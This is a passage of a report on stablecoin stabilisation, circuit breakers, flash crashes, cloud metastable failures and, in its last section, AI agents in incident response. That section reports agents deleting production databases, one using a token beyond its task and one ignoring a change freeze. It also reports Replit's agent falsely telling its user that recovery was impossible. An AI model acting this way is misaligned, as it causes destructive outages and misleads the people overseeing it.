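| Dai, March 2023 | Partly USDC | Accepted USDC at a full dollar | Daily limit, set high | US government, indirectly | About 90 cents, then recovery |
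| USDe, October 2025 | Cryptocurrencies hedged with futures | Binance sold customers' collateral at its own low price | No price floor | Binance, with compensation | About 65 cents on Binance, near a dollar on Curve |
| USD1, November 2026 | Cash and government debt | Redemption at a dollar for institutions | No general pause | Arbitrage traders | About 94 cents, recovery in about two hours |
| stUSDS, November 2026 | Loans secured by Sky's token | Paid whoever withdrew first | Empty pool, then a ban on new loans | The largest borrower | Withdrawals restricted for about two weeks; USDS stayed near a dollar |

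## Simulations that test changes to the stabiliser

A simulation can repeat the same kind of crisis with one rule changed. *Making Algorithmic Stablecoins More Stable* (Calandra, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) does this for Terra, using an artificial market and several versions of the swap contract.

### A model of Terra

The model has two markets, one where the stablecoin trades against a dollar token that never loses its peg, and one where LUNA trades against the same kind of token. The price is the ratio of the two tokens in the market's pool, so large trades move it more than small ones. At every step, the program makes one trade in each market. The probability that the trade is a sale starts at one half and changes by a small random amount each step. The typical size of these changes, σ, represents the market's volatility.

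Calandra and colleagues added two versions of a panic zone to produce collapses. In the first, panic starts when the stablecoin's price leaves the range from $0.95 to $1.05. The random changes in the selling probability then gain a bias of (1 − price) × σ per step, so at $0.90 the probability rises by an average of 0.1σ each step. In the second, panic starts when the selling probability passes 0.7, and the probability then follows a steep S-shaped curve.

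Traders are also more likely to use the swap contract as the price moves further from the peg. The paper's formula gives a probability of use in each step of 50% at the peg, 73% at five cents away and 95% at ten cents away.

### Thirty runs under rising stress

The main test raised σ about twentyfold over 100,000 steps. The researchers counted a collapse when the stablecoin fell below 50 cents and did not recover.

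| Rule | Collapses in 30 runs | Average step at which the coin collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Terra's original rule | 28 | 71,012 |
| Faster-recovering pool | 24 | 70,278 |
| Reserve worth 20% of the coin's supply | 7 | 86,559 |

The faster-recovering pool halved the contract's recovery period whenever redemptions pushed it far enough out of balance, which doubled the amount that holders could redeem cheaply in a crisis. Its advantage over the original rule may be due to chance, because a gap of at least four collapses would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two rules were equally good.

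The reserve's advantage is far too large to be due to chance, but it is partly due to the model's design. The reserve bought the stablecoin until its price was back at 95 cents. In the first version of the panic rule, panic ended at that same price, so every successful purchase stopped it by definition. The simulated sellers also ignored how much of the reserve was left, whereas UST's holders could see that Terraform's money was limited.

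A third proposal let holders join one of two queues once the coin fell to 95 cents, either to redeem it for LUNA or to redeem it for bitcoin from a reserve. The protocol chose which queue to serve based on the size of the reserve and the price. Over 100 runs, this cut the final supply of LUNA from about 10¹² tokens to about 10⁹. Calandra and colleagues do not report how often the coin kept its peg with the queues. The supply figure alone does not show this, because a large supply is partly a result of LUNA's low price as well as a cause of it.

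In a separate set of 270 runs at constant volatility, the researchers varied the size of the original contract's pool and its recovery period. The coin collapsed in 21 of 90 runs when the pool was 1% of the coin's supply, in two when it was 5%, and in none when it was 10%. Recovery periods of 24, 36 and 48 steps led to nine, five and nine collapses, with no clear pattern, but these periods covered only a twofold range, compared with a tenfold range for pool size. Terra's real pool in May 2022 was about 0.4% of the UST supply, smaller than any size tested.

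### Did the redemption limit break the peg?

A larger pool lets holders redeem more before the fee rises, so these simulations are relevant to a dispute about why UST fell. Cho (2023), in *A Token Economics Explanation for the De-Pegging of the Algorithmic Stablecoin*, argues that the limit on redemptions kept UST below a dollar, because no trader would pay more for UST than they could get by redeeming it after the fee. Kurovskiy and Rostova also consider the limit the main obstacle in the first days.

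The opposing view is that the death spiral caused the collapse, which fits the account by Pongmala and colleagues. If redemptions were destroying LUNA's value, the limit on redemptions was slowing the collapse, and a looser limit would have made it happen sooner.

If Cho is right, the price of UST should follow the value holders receive when they redeem, so a higher payout should raise the price. The opposing view is that faster redemption should push LUNA down and leave less value backing the remaining UST.

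Cho compared UST's redemption value with its market price minute by minute from 9 to 13 May. Redeeming one UST and selling the LUNA brought in 79 cents on average, while UST itself traded at an average of 74 cents. The two series had a correlation of 0.955. Past changes in the redemption value helped to predict UST's price at every delay from one to ten minutes, while prediction in the other direction was weaker and mostly disappeared after three minutes. This Granger test shows whether one series helps to forecast another, but not whether it causes it. A referee made that objection in the paper's published review and added that fear could also have driven the price. Cho, who had written that the result rebutted loss of trust as an explanation, then made the argument more cautious.

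Cho's figures for the spread, which average 20.7% and peak at 94.1%, depend on LUNA's market price, so they include both the fee and any gap between that price and the oracle's. In one minute the calculated spread was about −69%, which no fee could produce. Kurovskiy and Rostova calculated the fee from the oracle price alone and found an average of 20% and a maximum of 59%. The fee was therefore large, but the worst payouts also reflected LUNA's unstable price.

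In 81.5% of the minutes that Cho studied, redeeming UST paid more than selling it on the market. (Calandra and colleagues report this finding the wrong way round.) Traders could therefore profit by buying UST and redeeming it, and at first they did. According to Kurovskiy and Rostova, UST traded close to one dollar minus the fee on 9 and 10 May. From 11 May it fell further and further below that level, and arbitrage profits reached 200–400% in the last hours. A fee alone cannot explain profits that large, because traders would have competed them away. But the hundred most active arbitrageurs' share of redemptions fell from 40–60% on 11 May to less than 20% by 13 May. LUNA's price had become very hard to predict, and the oracle was wrong by up to 70%.

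The fee dropped on 12 May, but the peg did not return. Kurovskiy and Rostova attribute the drop to the removal of the redemption limit, but proposal 1164 was still days from taking effect. The fee fell automatically whenever redemptions slowed, so it more likely dropped because the arbitrageurs had left. A lower fee was not enough to bring buyers back by then, though this doesn't show what a looser limit would have done earlier.

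The models cannot fill that gap. In Kurovskiy and Rostova's two-period model, the fee falls from 32.5% to 28.5%, but UST still drops from 44 to 37 cents, mainly because LUNA becomes much more volatile. Changing only the fee rule raises the UST price by about five cents. But they set LUNA's volatility themselves, so faster redemption cannot increase it in the model. In Calandra and colleagues' model, neither panic rule depends on LUNA's price, so a crash in LUNA does not by itself frighten UST holders into selling. A larger pool can help in this model, but it cannot set off the loop that the opposing side fears.

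The launch of Fei, another stablecoin, in April 2021 offers some support for Cho. *Designing Autonomous Markets for Stablecoin Monetary Policy* (2022) describes how holders got out by selling Fei for Ether in a pool whose fee rose with the square of the amount sold. The coin lost its peg despite ample reserves. However, Fei's reserves were outside assets, so redemptions did not destroy their value the way they destroyed LUNA's.

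Both sides may be right about different days. While LUNA could still absorb sales, the limit probably did more harm than good by holding UST below a dollar. Once each dollar of redemptions removed more than a dollar of LUNA's value, a looser limit would have used up the backing faster. But if LUNA was going to fall anyway, delaying redemptions meant creating far more of it later. Nobody has yet separated the fall that redemptions caused from the fall that would have happened without them.

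### Detecting attacks automatically

Another approach leaves the redemption rule unchanged and blocks dangerous transactions before they take effect. In *Defending the Peg*, Zeng, Ye and Li (2026) trained a neural network to detect signs of theft or price manipulation in transactions waiting to join the blockchain. These signs include a large amount, unusually complex instructions, a sharp effect on prices, or a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. If the estimated probability of an attack is 85% or more, the system blocks the transaction and triggers further defences.

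The researchers generated 100,000 simulated transactions, of which 5% were attacks. In each of ten rounds, they trained the network on 80,000 transactions and tested it on the other 20,000. On average it caught 97.7% of the attacks, but only 60.7% of its alarms were correct. Each decision took between 1.5 and 2.8 milliseconds, excluding network delays. Its overall accuracy was 96.6%, only slightly above the 95% that a system would score by never raising an alarm.

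False alarms would be a much bigger problem if attacks were rarer. The detector flagged about 3.4% of harmless transactions. If one transaction in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise roughly 350 false alarms for every attack it caught. Zeng and colleagues gave simulated attackers an 85% chance of using a flash loan and ordinary traders an 8% chance, so the detector learned to recognise patterns that the researchers had written into the data.

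Separate tests replayed three kinds of attack against deliberately vulnerable contracts, first without defences and then with them. A delay between a vote and its execution, for example, stopped an attacker who had borrowed voting tokens for a single transaction. Terra's week-long vote offered similar protection but made decisions slower.

None of these tests involved a run, where each redemption can be legitimate but the total is dangerous. For algorithmic coins, Zeng and colleagues propose a circuit breaker that stops creating and destroying tokens when the price is too far from its peg, but they did not test it. On Terra, it would have stopped the printing of LUNA but also prevented everyone from redeeming through the contract, so the dispute over the redemption limit applies to it too.

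### A controller with a spending cap

*A Control Theoretic Approach to Decentralized AI Economy Stabilization* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network that sells computing power for AI and pays its operators in a token. A treasury supports the token by buying it when its price falls. The controller responds to the current error, the running total of past errors and the speed of change. It stops adding to the total when the treasury is empty, because it can no longer act. Earlier work, including *A Control Theoretic Approach to Infrastructure-Centric Blockchain Tokenomics* (2022), had already treated such economies as systems that a controller could steer.

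The results come from 1,000 runs of each scenario. In highly volatile markets, the controller cut price volatility by about 66% compared with no intervention. Under the controller, 8.1% of operators left, compared with 19.5% under a simpler rule that bought whenever the price fell below its recent average. The controller needed all three of its parts. With the running total but no response to speed, it overshot by 25.4%, compared with 8.4% for the full version. Without the running total, it left a persistent error of about 4%.

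The study also shows that a safe setting can become dangerous as a market shrinks. If the trading pool holds $10 million on its dollar side, a purchase of $100,000 raises the token's price by about 2%. If the pool holds $1 million, the same purchase raises it by 21%. With the same settings, the controller's correction is then about ten times as strong, which can make a stable loop oscillate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the settings must weaken in proportion as the market shrinks.

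They argue that their spending cap does this automatically, because the controller may spend only a fixed share of the treasury in each period. But the cap depends on the size of the treasury, not the depth of the market, so a controller with a large treasury could still overreact in a thin market. The cap does prevent the controller from spending everything at once. At 10% per period, 44 periods of maximum spending with no income would leave about 1% of the treasury. Their proof that the treasury never reaches zero omits the network's running costs, which could empty it.

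These results do not apply directly to a stablecoin because the controller targets a moving average of the token's own price. That target falls during a long decline, whereas a stablecoin has to return to one dollar.

### The modeller writes the panic rule

All these simulations rely on assumptions about how frightened people behave, and the assumptions differ widely. In the price version by Calandra and colleagues, nobody panics until the price is five cents from the peg. After that, the pressure is proportional to the gap, so it is four times as strong at 40 cents as at 10. Hammerl (2025), in *Optimal Control of Reserve Asset Portfolios for Stablecoins*, studies a fully reserved coin and uses no such threshold. Extra redemptions grow with the square of the gap, so a 40-cent gap adds 16 times as many as a 10-cent one. *Stablecoins and the Emerging Hybrid Monetary Ecosystems* (2025) gives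 each day a small chance, such as 0.1%, of a mass redemption of around 5% of the supply. For comparison, holders redeemed about 26% of all UST in one week of May 2022 by Kurovskiy and Rostova's count, which is lower than that of Liu and colleagues.

The studies also define failure differently. Hammerl counts a severe loss of the peg only when the coin is at 15 cents or less, so UST at 20 cents would not qualify. Calandra and colleagues set the threshold at 50 cents.

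The outcome of a simulation can depend on a single setting. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates AI financial advisers whose similar decisions can move a market. When the modellers raised one cap from 2 to 3, one of three economies without their proposed safeguards collapsed, while all three with them remained stable.

Assumptions about who holds the coin also matter. Calandra and colleagues had no data on UST holdings, so they based holding sizes on an exponential distribution fitted to bitcoin wallets. Under such a distribution, the largest 109 of 160,000 depositors would own about 0.6% of the deposits, whereas in Anchor they owned about 40%. The model therefore has almost none of the very large holders who left first in the real run, and its steadily rising volatility poorly represents their sudden departure. Calandra and colleagues acknowledge that how they model human behaviour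 is approximate and recommend using real market data.

Better data would help, but a panic rule that closely fits past crises can still fail in a new one. For example, Maker's one-for-one exchange of USDC for Dai removed Dai's premium but later pulled Dai below a dollar when USDC lost its peg. The exchange would have passed a simulation based only on the earlier crisis, because USDC had held its value throughout. Designers can reduce this risk by testing each change under several panic rules and against failures of the assets they consider safe.

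## Automated pauses and failures in stock markets and cloud computing

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses in real panics, so researchers can see from the records how frightened traders behaved instead of having to assume it. Cloud companies have similar records of software reacting to other software. In both fields, some automatic safeguards worked, while others removed buyers or machines that could have helped.

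### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on a single exchange in Chicago. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' joint report on what happened. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of whatever the market had traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. (Kirilenko and colleagues label these times as Chicago time, but they are New York time.)

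The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. But volume also rises in a panic because traders resell the same contracts to each other. According to the regulators' report, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more.

A simple calculation shows how such a rule can feed itself. Suppose the market trades B contracts a minute without the program, and each contract the program sells leads to g contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and any resales. Total volume V then follows

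V(t+1) = B + 0.09·g·V(t)

If g is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If g is above 11, volume grows every minute, and the program's sales grow with it. It is unclear from the published totals whether g ever exceeded 11, but buying capacity was small. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of the traders who normally act as intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

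At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, because the next trades would have set off a chain of stop orders and moved the price by more than six index points. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning. Prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini had recovered nearly all of its losses.

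CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing buy orders, but it owns the exchange and has an interest in saying so. The pause also came exactly at the contract's low for the day (IFM, 2011), and a pause at an extreme price may precede a rebound that was about to happen anyway. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (2010) reports that the selling program kept running after the pause, until 2:51, and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts into a rising market. A shortage of buyers therefore explains the low better than the size of the sale alone.

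Sources also disagree about how much the program was to blame. FOW puts net sales by all long-term sellers at about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, so the program accounted for less than half. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Menkveld and Yueshen showing that half of the program's orders were limit orders, which wait for a buyer at a stated price. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent an order designed to execute immediately.

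Individual shares had no such coordinated pause, and many fell further after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. According to the regulators, many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far. These pauses protected each firm from trading on bad data, but together they removed buyers from the market.

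The Chicago exchange later added a pause based on how fast prices change. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) explains that a large enough move in one leading contract can stop trading in a group of related futures and their options. This prevents a crash from spreading to related markets, but it also stops markets that may be working normally.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

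Knight Capital, a firm that executed share orders for other brokers, had no automatic stop when it needed one on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, its order router responded to 212 small customer orders by sending out millions of orders, which resulted in over four million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

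Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, and a reused setting switched it back on. The router was supposed to split each customer's order into smaller ones and stop when they added up to the full order. The old function no longer received the count of completed trades, so it kept sending orders.

Knight kept trading while its staff looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too. Their guess about the cause was reasonable, but they had to test it on a live market while losing about $10 million a minute. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* puts the total loss at $460 million. Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but the tool was not connected to the router and could not stop it.

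Advisor.ca reports that Knight's systems had sent emails mentioning the router and an error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with incoming orders. Executions averaged about 1,500 a second, so even a crude limit based on that comparison could have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule requiring such safeguards.

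### Over a thousand pauses on 24 August 2015

The regulator had meanwhile introduced pauses for individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that, under rules approved in June 2010, a stock that moved 10% within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes on every American exchange. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement that the regulator approved in 2012, limit up-limit down, which forbids trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the last five minutes. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes.

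On 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, this rule paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* notes that 1,058 of these pauses were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. The pauses affected 327 of these products, an average of more than three pauses each.

Traders use arbitrage to keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket, much as they keep a stablecoin close to a dollar. That morning they often did not know what the basket was worth. Five minutes after the market opened, only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had begun trading, according to the regulator's research note, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The volume of orders near the best price in exchange-traded products was more than 90%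 below normal.

The pause rule also relied on poor reference prices. If a security had no trade in its opening auction, the rule used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Suppose a fund is worth $58, but the only orders are a bid at $20 and an offer at $60. The midpoint is $40, and a 10% band runs from $36 to $44, so the rule forbids a trade at the fair price. A later SEC document cites the exchanges' finding that most pauses occurred in securities without an opening trade. The exchanges changed the reference price in July 2016.

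Limits on the reopening price then slowed the recovery. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* describes the regulator's criticism of these limits on NYSE Arca, where many of the funds traded. For example, if a fund worth $60 last traded at $40 and the limit is 5%, it cannot reopen above $42. If the price did not change in trading between pauses, the fund would need nine auctions to get back to $60.

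The rule also missed some large falls. Six of the 41 biggest companies dropped more than 20% soon after they opened, but only one of the six had a pause.

A separate breaker for the whole market was not triggered either. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the breaker's thresholds as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, because it still used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not started trading in New York. The old prices may have helped, because the fund reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute pause starting at the low would have blocked the recovery.

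Exchanges also had different rules for restarting trading, and the fund industry's association, ICI, thought this might have added to the volatility. NYSE Arca proposed a remedy in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (Federal Register, 2016). If market orders remained unmatched at the end of a pause, or the reopening price would be outside its limits, the exchange would extend the pause by five minutes and widen the limit on the side under pressure.

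Suppose a stock has a band from $95 to $105 and sellers force a pause at $95. The changes would be:

| Time since the pause began | Lowest permitted reopening price | Highest permitted reopening price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $90.25 | $105 |
| 10 minutes | $85.50 | $105 |
| 15 minutes | $80.75 | $105 |

The first extension lasts the full five minutes. Later ones end as soon as buyers and sellers can agree on a permitted price, and there can be as many as necessary. Markets Media's *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the regulator adopted reopening guidelines after it became clear that pauses could prevent a stock from recovering.

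### The magnet effect

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted less than a week. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. On the 7th, it reached the second threshold within a minute or two of the pause ending, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

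Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before an expected halt and so bring it closer. For example, a trader might want to sell when the index is down 6%. Selling immediately costs an extra 0.5%, because prices are already falling fast, while being locked in overnight would cost an expected 3%. Selling immediately is then worthwhile if the chance of a closure is above one in six. Each sale raises that chance, which gives other traders more reason to sell. A stablecoin issuer known to freeze withdrawals at a certain price could create the same incentive.

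The cost of being caught in a halt depends on how long it lasts. If a five-minute pause would cost this trader only 0.4%, the trader never gains by rushing to avoid it. Two studies of individual shares are consistent with this reasoning, although they use different methods and examine different markets.

In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2009), Hsieh, Kim and Yang studied transactions in Taiwan, where a share could not move more than 7% from the previous day's close. They estimated that a further rise became more likely when the price was within nine ticks (minimum price steps) of the upper limit, and a further fall when it was within four ticks of the lower one. In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), Abad and Pascual studied the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a five-minute auction instead of a restriction that could last all day. They found no sign that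 the limits attracted prices.

What happened in the United States in March 2020 also counts against a strong magnet effect, at least where thresholds are set differently from China's. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days that month, which stopped trading for 15 minutes each time, but it never reached the next threshold at 13%. The American thresholds were six percentage points apart. China's were only two points apart, and reaching the higher one closed the market for the day. However, four pauses in one month are a small sample, and the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily at the time.

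South Korea has a narrower kind of pause. On 7 April 2025, after futures on its main index had fallen more than 5%, the exchange suspended automated sell orders for five minutes while other trading continued. Because people can still sell by hand during such a pause, they have less reason to rush.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Cloud engineers use the term metastable failure for a breakdown that continues after its original cause is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave a common description to outages that look different. Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, recommended the paper but pointed out that control engineers and others had long known about such problems.

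Retries are the most familiar cause. When a request gets no answer, the software that sent it tries again. This helps if the message was lost, but it adds to the load if the server is overloaded. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients normally send 30 per step and retry any request that has waited four steps.

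With those settings, the reversal point for a simple queue is about 140 waiting requests. Below that, new requests get an answer within four steps, and the queue shrinks by five per step. Above it, each new request goes out at least twice, so the load doubles to 60 per step and the server falls further behind. If demand jumps to 50 per step for eight steps, it leaves 120 requests waiting, which the server clears in another 24 steps. If the surge lasts 12 steps, the queue passes 140 and keeps growing after demand returns to normal. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

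Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that components which are stable on their own can destabilise one another, and that overload is only a symptom of this. In one of their cases, from a large gaming company, the number of active servers swung up and down, much as in the delay example, where the agent keeps ordering machines because its reading is old. For retry storms, they suggest waiting longer after each failed attempt or, better, serving original requests before retries.

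Such failures are damaging partly because efficient systems run close to the reversal point. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of common answers, can handle 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

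Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and listed 21 probable or possible metastable failures, which lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days. Retries sustained more than half of them, and in over 55% of cases engineers recovered by turning away or slowing some of the work. About 45% of the triggers involved engineers' errors or hidden bugs. The sample covers only failures serious enough for someone to publish a report, so it is weak evidence of how often retries cause harm.

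*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulators and imitation services to predict when a system is vulnerable. Amazon published the paper on its research site in the same year that it had an outage of this kind.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The outage began in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB, a database, and look up its network address in the domain name system (DNS). Automated software kept that address up to date.

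One program, the planner, regularly produced new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the enactor, applied these lists. Before starting, each enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use. That night one enactor was unusually slow, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address its check was out of date, so it replaced a newer list with its old one. Meanwhile a faster enactor had finished applying a newer list and begun deleting old ones, and it deleted the list that the slow enactor had just applied. This left DynamoDB's main address empty, and the automation could not repair it.

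Engineers identified the problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25. This fixed the original fault, but disruption continued for almost 12 more hours.

Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual machines on physical servers. Its management software can start new machines on a server only while it holds a current lease, a kind of regular check-in, for that server. Many leases expired while the DynamoDB database was unavailable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Machines already running stayed healthy, but new ones could not start. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected management machines, which cleared their queues. All leases were restored by 5:28.

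That recovery created another backlog in the software that sends network settings to new machines, so some machines entered service before they could communicate properly. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, run automatic health checks and remove any machine that fails. Checks on healthy machines alternated between failing and passing. This constant switching overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays caused it to take whole data-centre zones out of service.

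If three zones each run at 60% of capacity, removing one raises the other two to 90%, and removing two would leave the last with 180% of the work it can handle. A health check can therefore remove one bad machine safely but do serious damage if it removes many good ones. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal of zones. The healthy capacity returned, and the connection errors stopped.

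Engineers had to restrain several automatic systems during and after the outage:

| Automation | What engineers did |
|---|---|
| EC2's lease management | Limited incoming work from 4:14 a.m. and restarted some machines |
| Replacement of machines for Redshift, a data service | Stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. |
| Load balancers' removal of zones | Switched it off from 9:36 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. |
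| Background jobs in Lambda, a service that runs customers' code | Slowed them so that urgent requests could go first |
| DynamoDB's address planner and enactors | Switched them off worldwide after the outage |

AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event, but some Redshift customers waited until 4:05 the next morning for service to recover. The company planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to slow incoming work in EC2 according to queue length. A limit based on queue length is closer to the reversal point than a fixed limit would be. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* points out that AWS's report does not explain why one enactor was so slow, or whether similar incidents had happened before.

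### Pause length, restarting and learning

A five-second pause was apparently enough in May 2010 because potential buyers needed little more than time to enter orders. An advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked but warned that it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In August 2015, five-minute pauses were often too short because traders were waiting for other shares to open. Amazon kept its zone removal switched off for four and a half hours, until shortly after EC2 recovered. The useful length of a pause seems to depend on what must change before restarting is safe, which a fixed timer cannot measure.

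The authority to restart matters because a restart in the wrong place can undo the pause. In 2015, other exchanges could resume trading a stock ten minutes after a pause began, even if its main exchange had not found a reopening price. The later proposals made the other exchanges wait for the main one. That created a single point of failure, so the proposals also had to specify what would happen if the main exchange had a technical fault. Amazon's engineers decided when to lift the limits on EC2 and did so gradually from 11:23 a.m. to 1:50 p.m.

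Some evidence suggests that traders learn during pauses but do not necessarily calm down. Hautsch and Horvath's *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) compared Nasdaq order records with and without pauses. Pauses helped prices to reflect information, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. Reopening auctions also need participants. Eric Noll, the head of the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers had often stayed out of these auctions in August 2015, which prolonged the cycle of halts (SIFMA, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*).

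Amazon's engineers had time to investigate but no established procedure for recovering the leases. They tried several remedies before limiting incoming work, nearly two hours after DynamoDB's addresses were restored. The company has since said it will test this recovery process at scale.

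## AI agents that act in emergencies: incidents and experiments

The automatic systems that Amazon's engineers had to restrain in October 2025 followed fixed rules. Cloud companies are now handing some of the same repair work to AI agents, which choose their own steps.

### What agents may already do alone

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a repair agent called DevOps Agent. When a customer's alarm goes off, the agent starts investigating without waiting for a person (InfoQ, 2026). According to AWS, it then diagnoses the fault and recommends a plan for fixing it. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, can carry out the plan. In a setup that AWS has published, Kiro changes the customer's code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person has to approve. That approval is the only human step, and it starts the deployment.

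Some customers rely on the agent for more than plans. In a testimonial that AWS published, one company says it uses the agent to make decisions during disaster-recovery drills, and that the drills now take 1 hour 42 minutes instead of two and a half hours and need one engineer instead of several.

Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent at Railway, a smaller hosting company, can manage services, diagnose failed deployments and propose code changes, but that a user must review any destructive operation before it takes effect.

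Agents also handle money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure of more than 150,000 AI-agent trading accounts at the brokerage Robinhood by September 2026. Other agents hold cryptocurrency wallets and can sign payments.

### Repairs that deleted things

In late April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent found a credential mismatch in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume hosted on Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS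 Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Railway blames the incident partly on the agent and partly on its own product. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and Railway's process for creating tokens had not made it clear which level of access to choose. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. It also recovered all the data, so the "significant data loss" in the OECD's entry was temporary.

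The second case is more disputed. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says it affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Employees also described a second outage, in which engineers had let another Amazon agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon says the claim that a second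 event affected AWS is entirely false.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, and the employees' account could be true even if the permissions were too broad. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious choice by Kiro would have prevented the deletion. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an obvious interest in blaming the permissions.

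An agent can also make an emergency worse by misinforming the people handling it. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software companies, although SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, but SaaStr says the false information nearly stopped him. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

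Human sign-off might not have caught a mistake of that kind. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early 2026, and the company says AI tools played a part in only one. In that case, according to Fortune (2026), an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was relying on old information, much as Terra's swap contract used an old price while LUNA was falling.

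### Rebuilding the incidents

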